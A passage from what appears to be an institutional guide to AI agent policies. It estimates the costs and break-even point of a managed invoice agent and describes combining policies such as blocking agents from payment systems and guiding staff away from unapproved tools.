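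### Matching the policy to the work

A managed agent pays for itself only if there is enough work for it. Suppose setting up the invoice agent takes IT and other staff 150 hours at $60 an hour, or $9,000, and supervising it takes 3 hours a week, or $180. The desktop, licence and agent fees come to at most about $197 a week. After these weekly costs, the office gains about $511 a week and recovers the set-up cost in 18 weeks, before the first six-month approval expires.

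If the office handled 30 invoices a week instead of 300, the agent would save $89 a week, less than the cost of supervising it. The office should then enter its invoices by hand or share a managed agent with other departments. If it has no IT staff, it could pay an outside provider to run the agent. In Professional Security's *NCSC on 'Shadow AI'*, Jamie Akhtar, chief executive of the security company CyberSmart, suggests this option for smaller firms.

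An institution can also use the four policies side by side. The finance office could use a managed agent for invoices and block all other agents from the accounting system and the browsers that staff use to release payments. Staff who want an agent to compare train times or summarise public web pages could use a business edition under short written rules, since these tasks don't justify a review lasting weeks. Anyone who reports an unapproved tool should get help moving the work to an approved one, so that others contact IT before installing anything.
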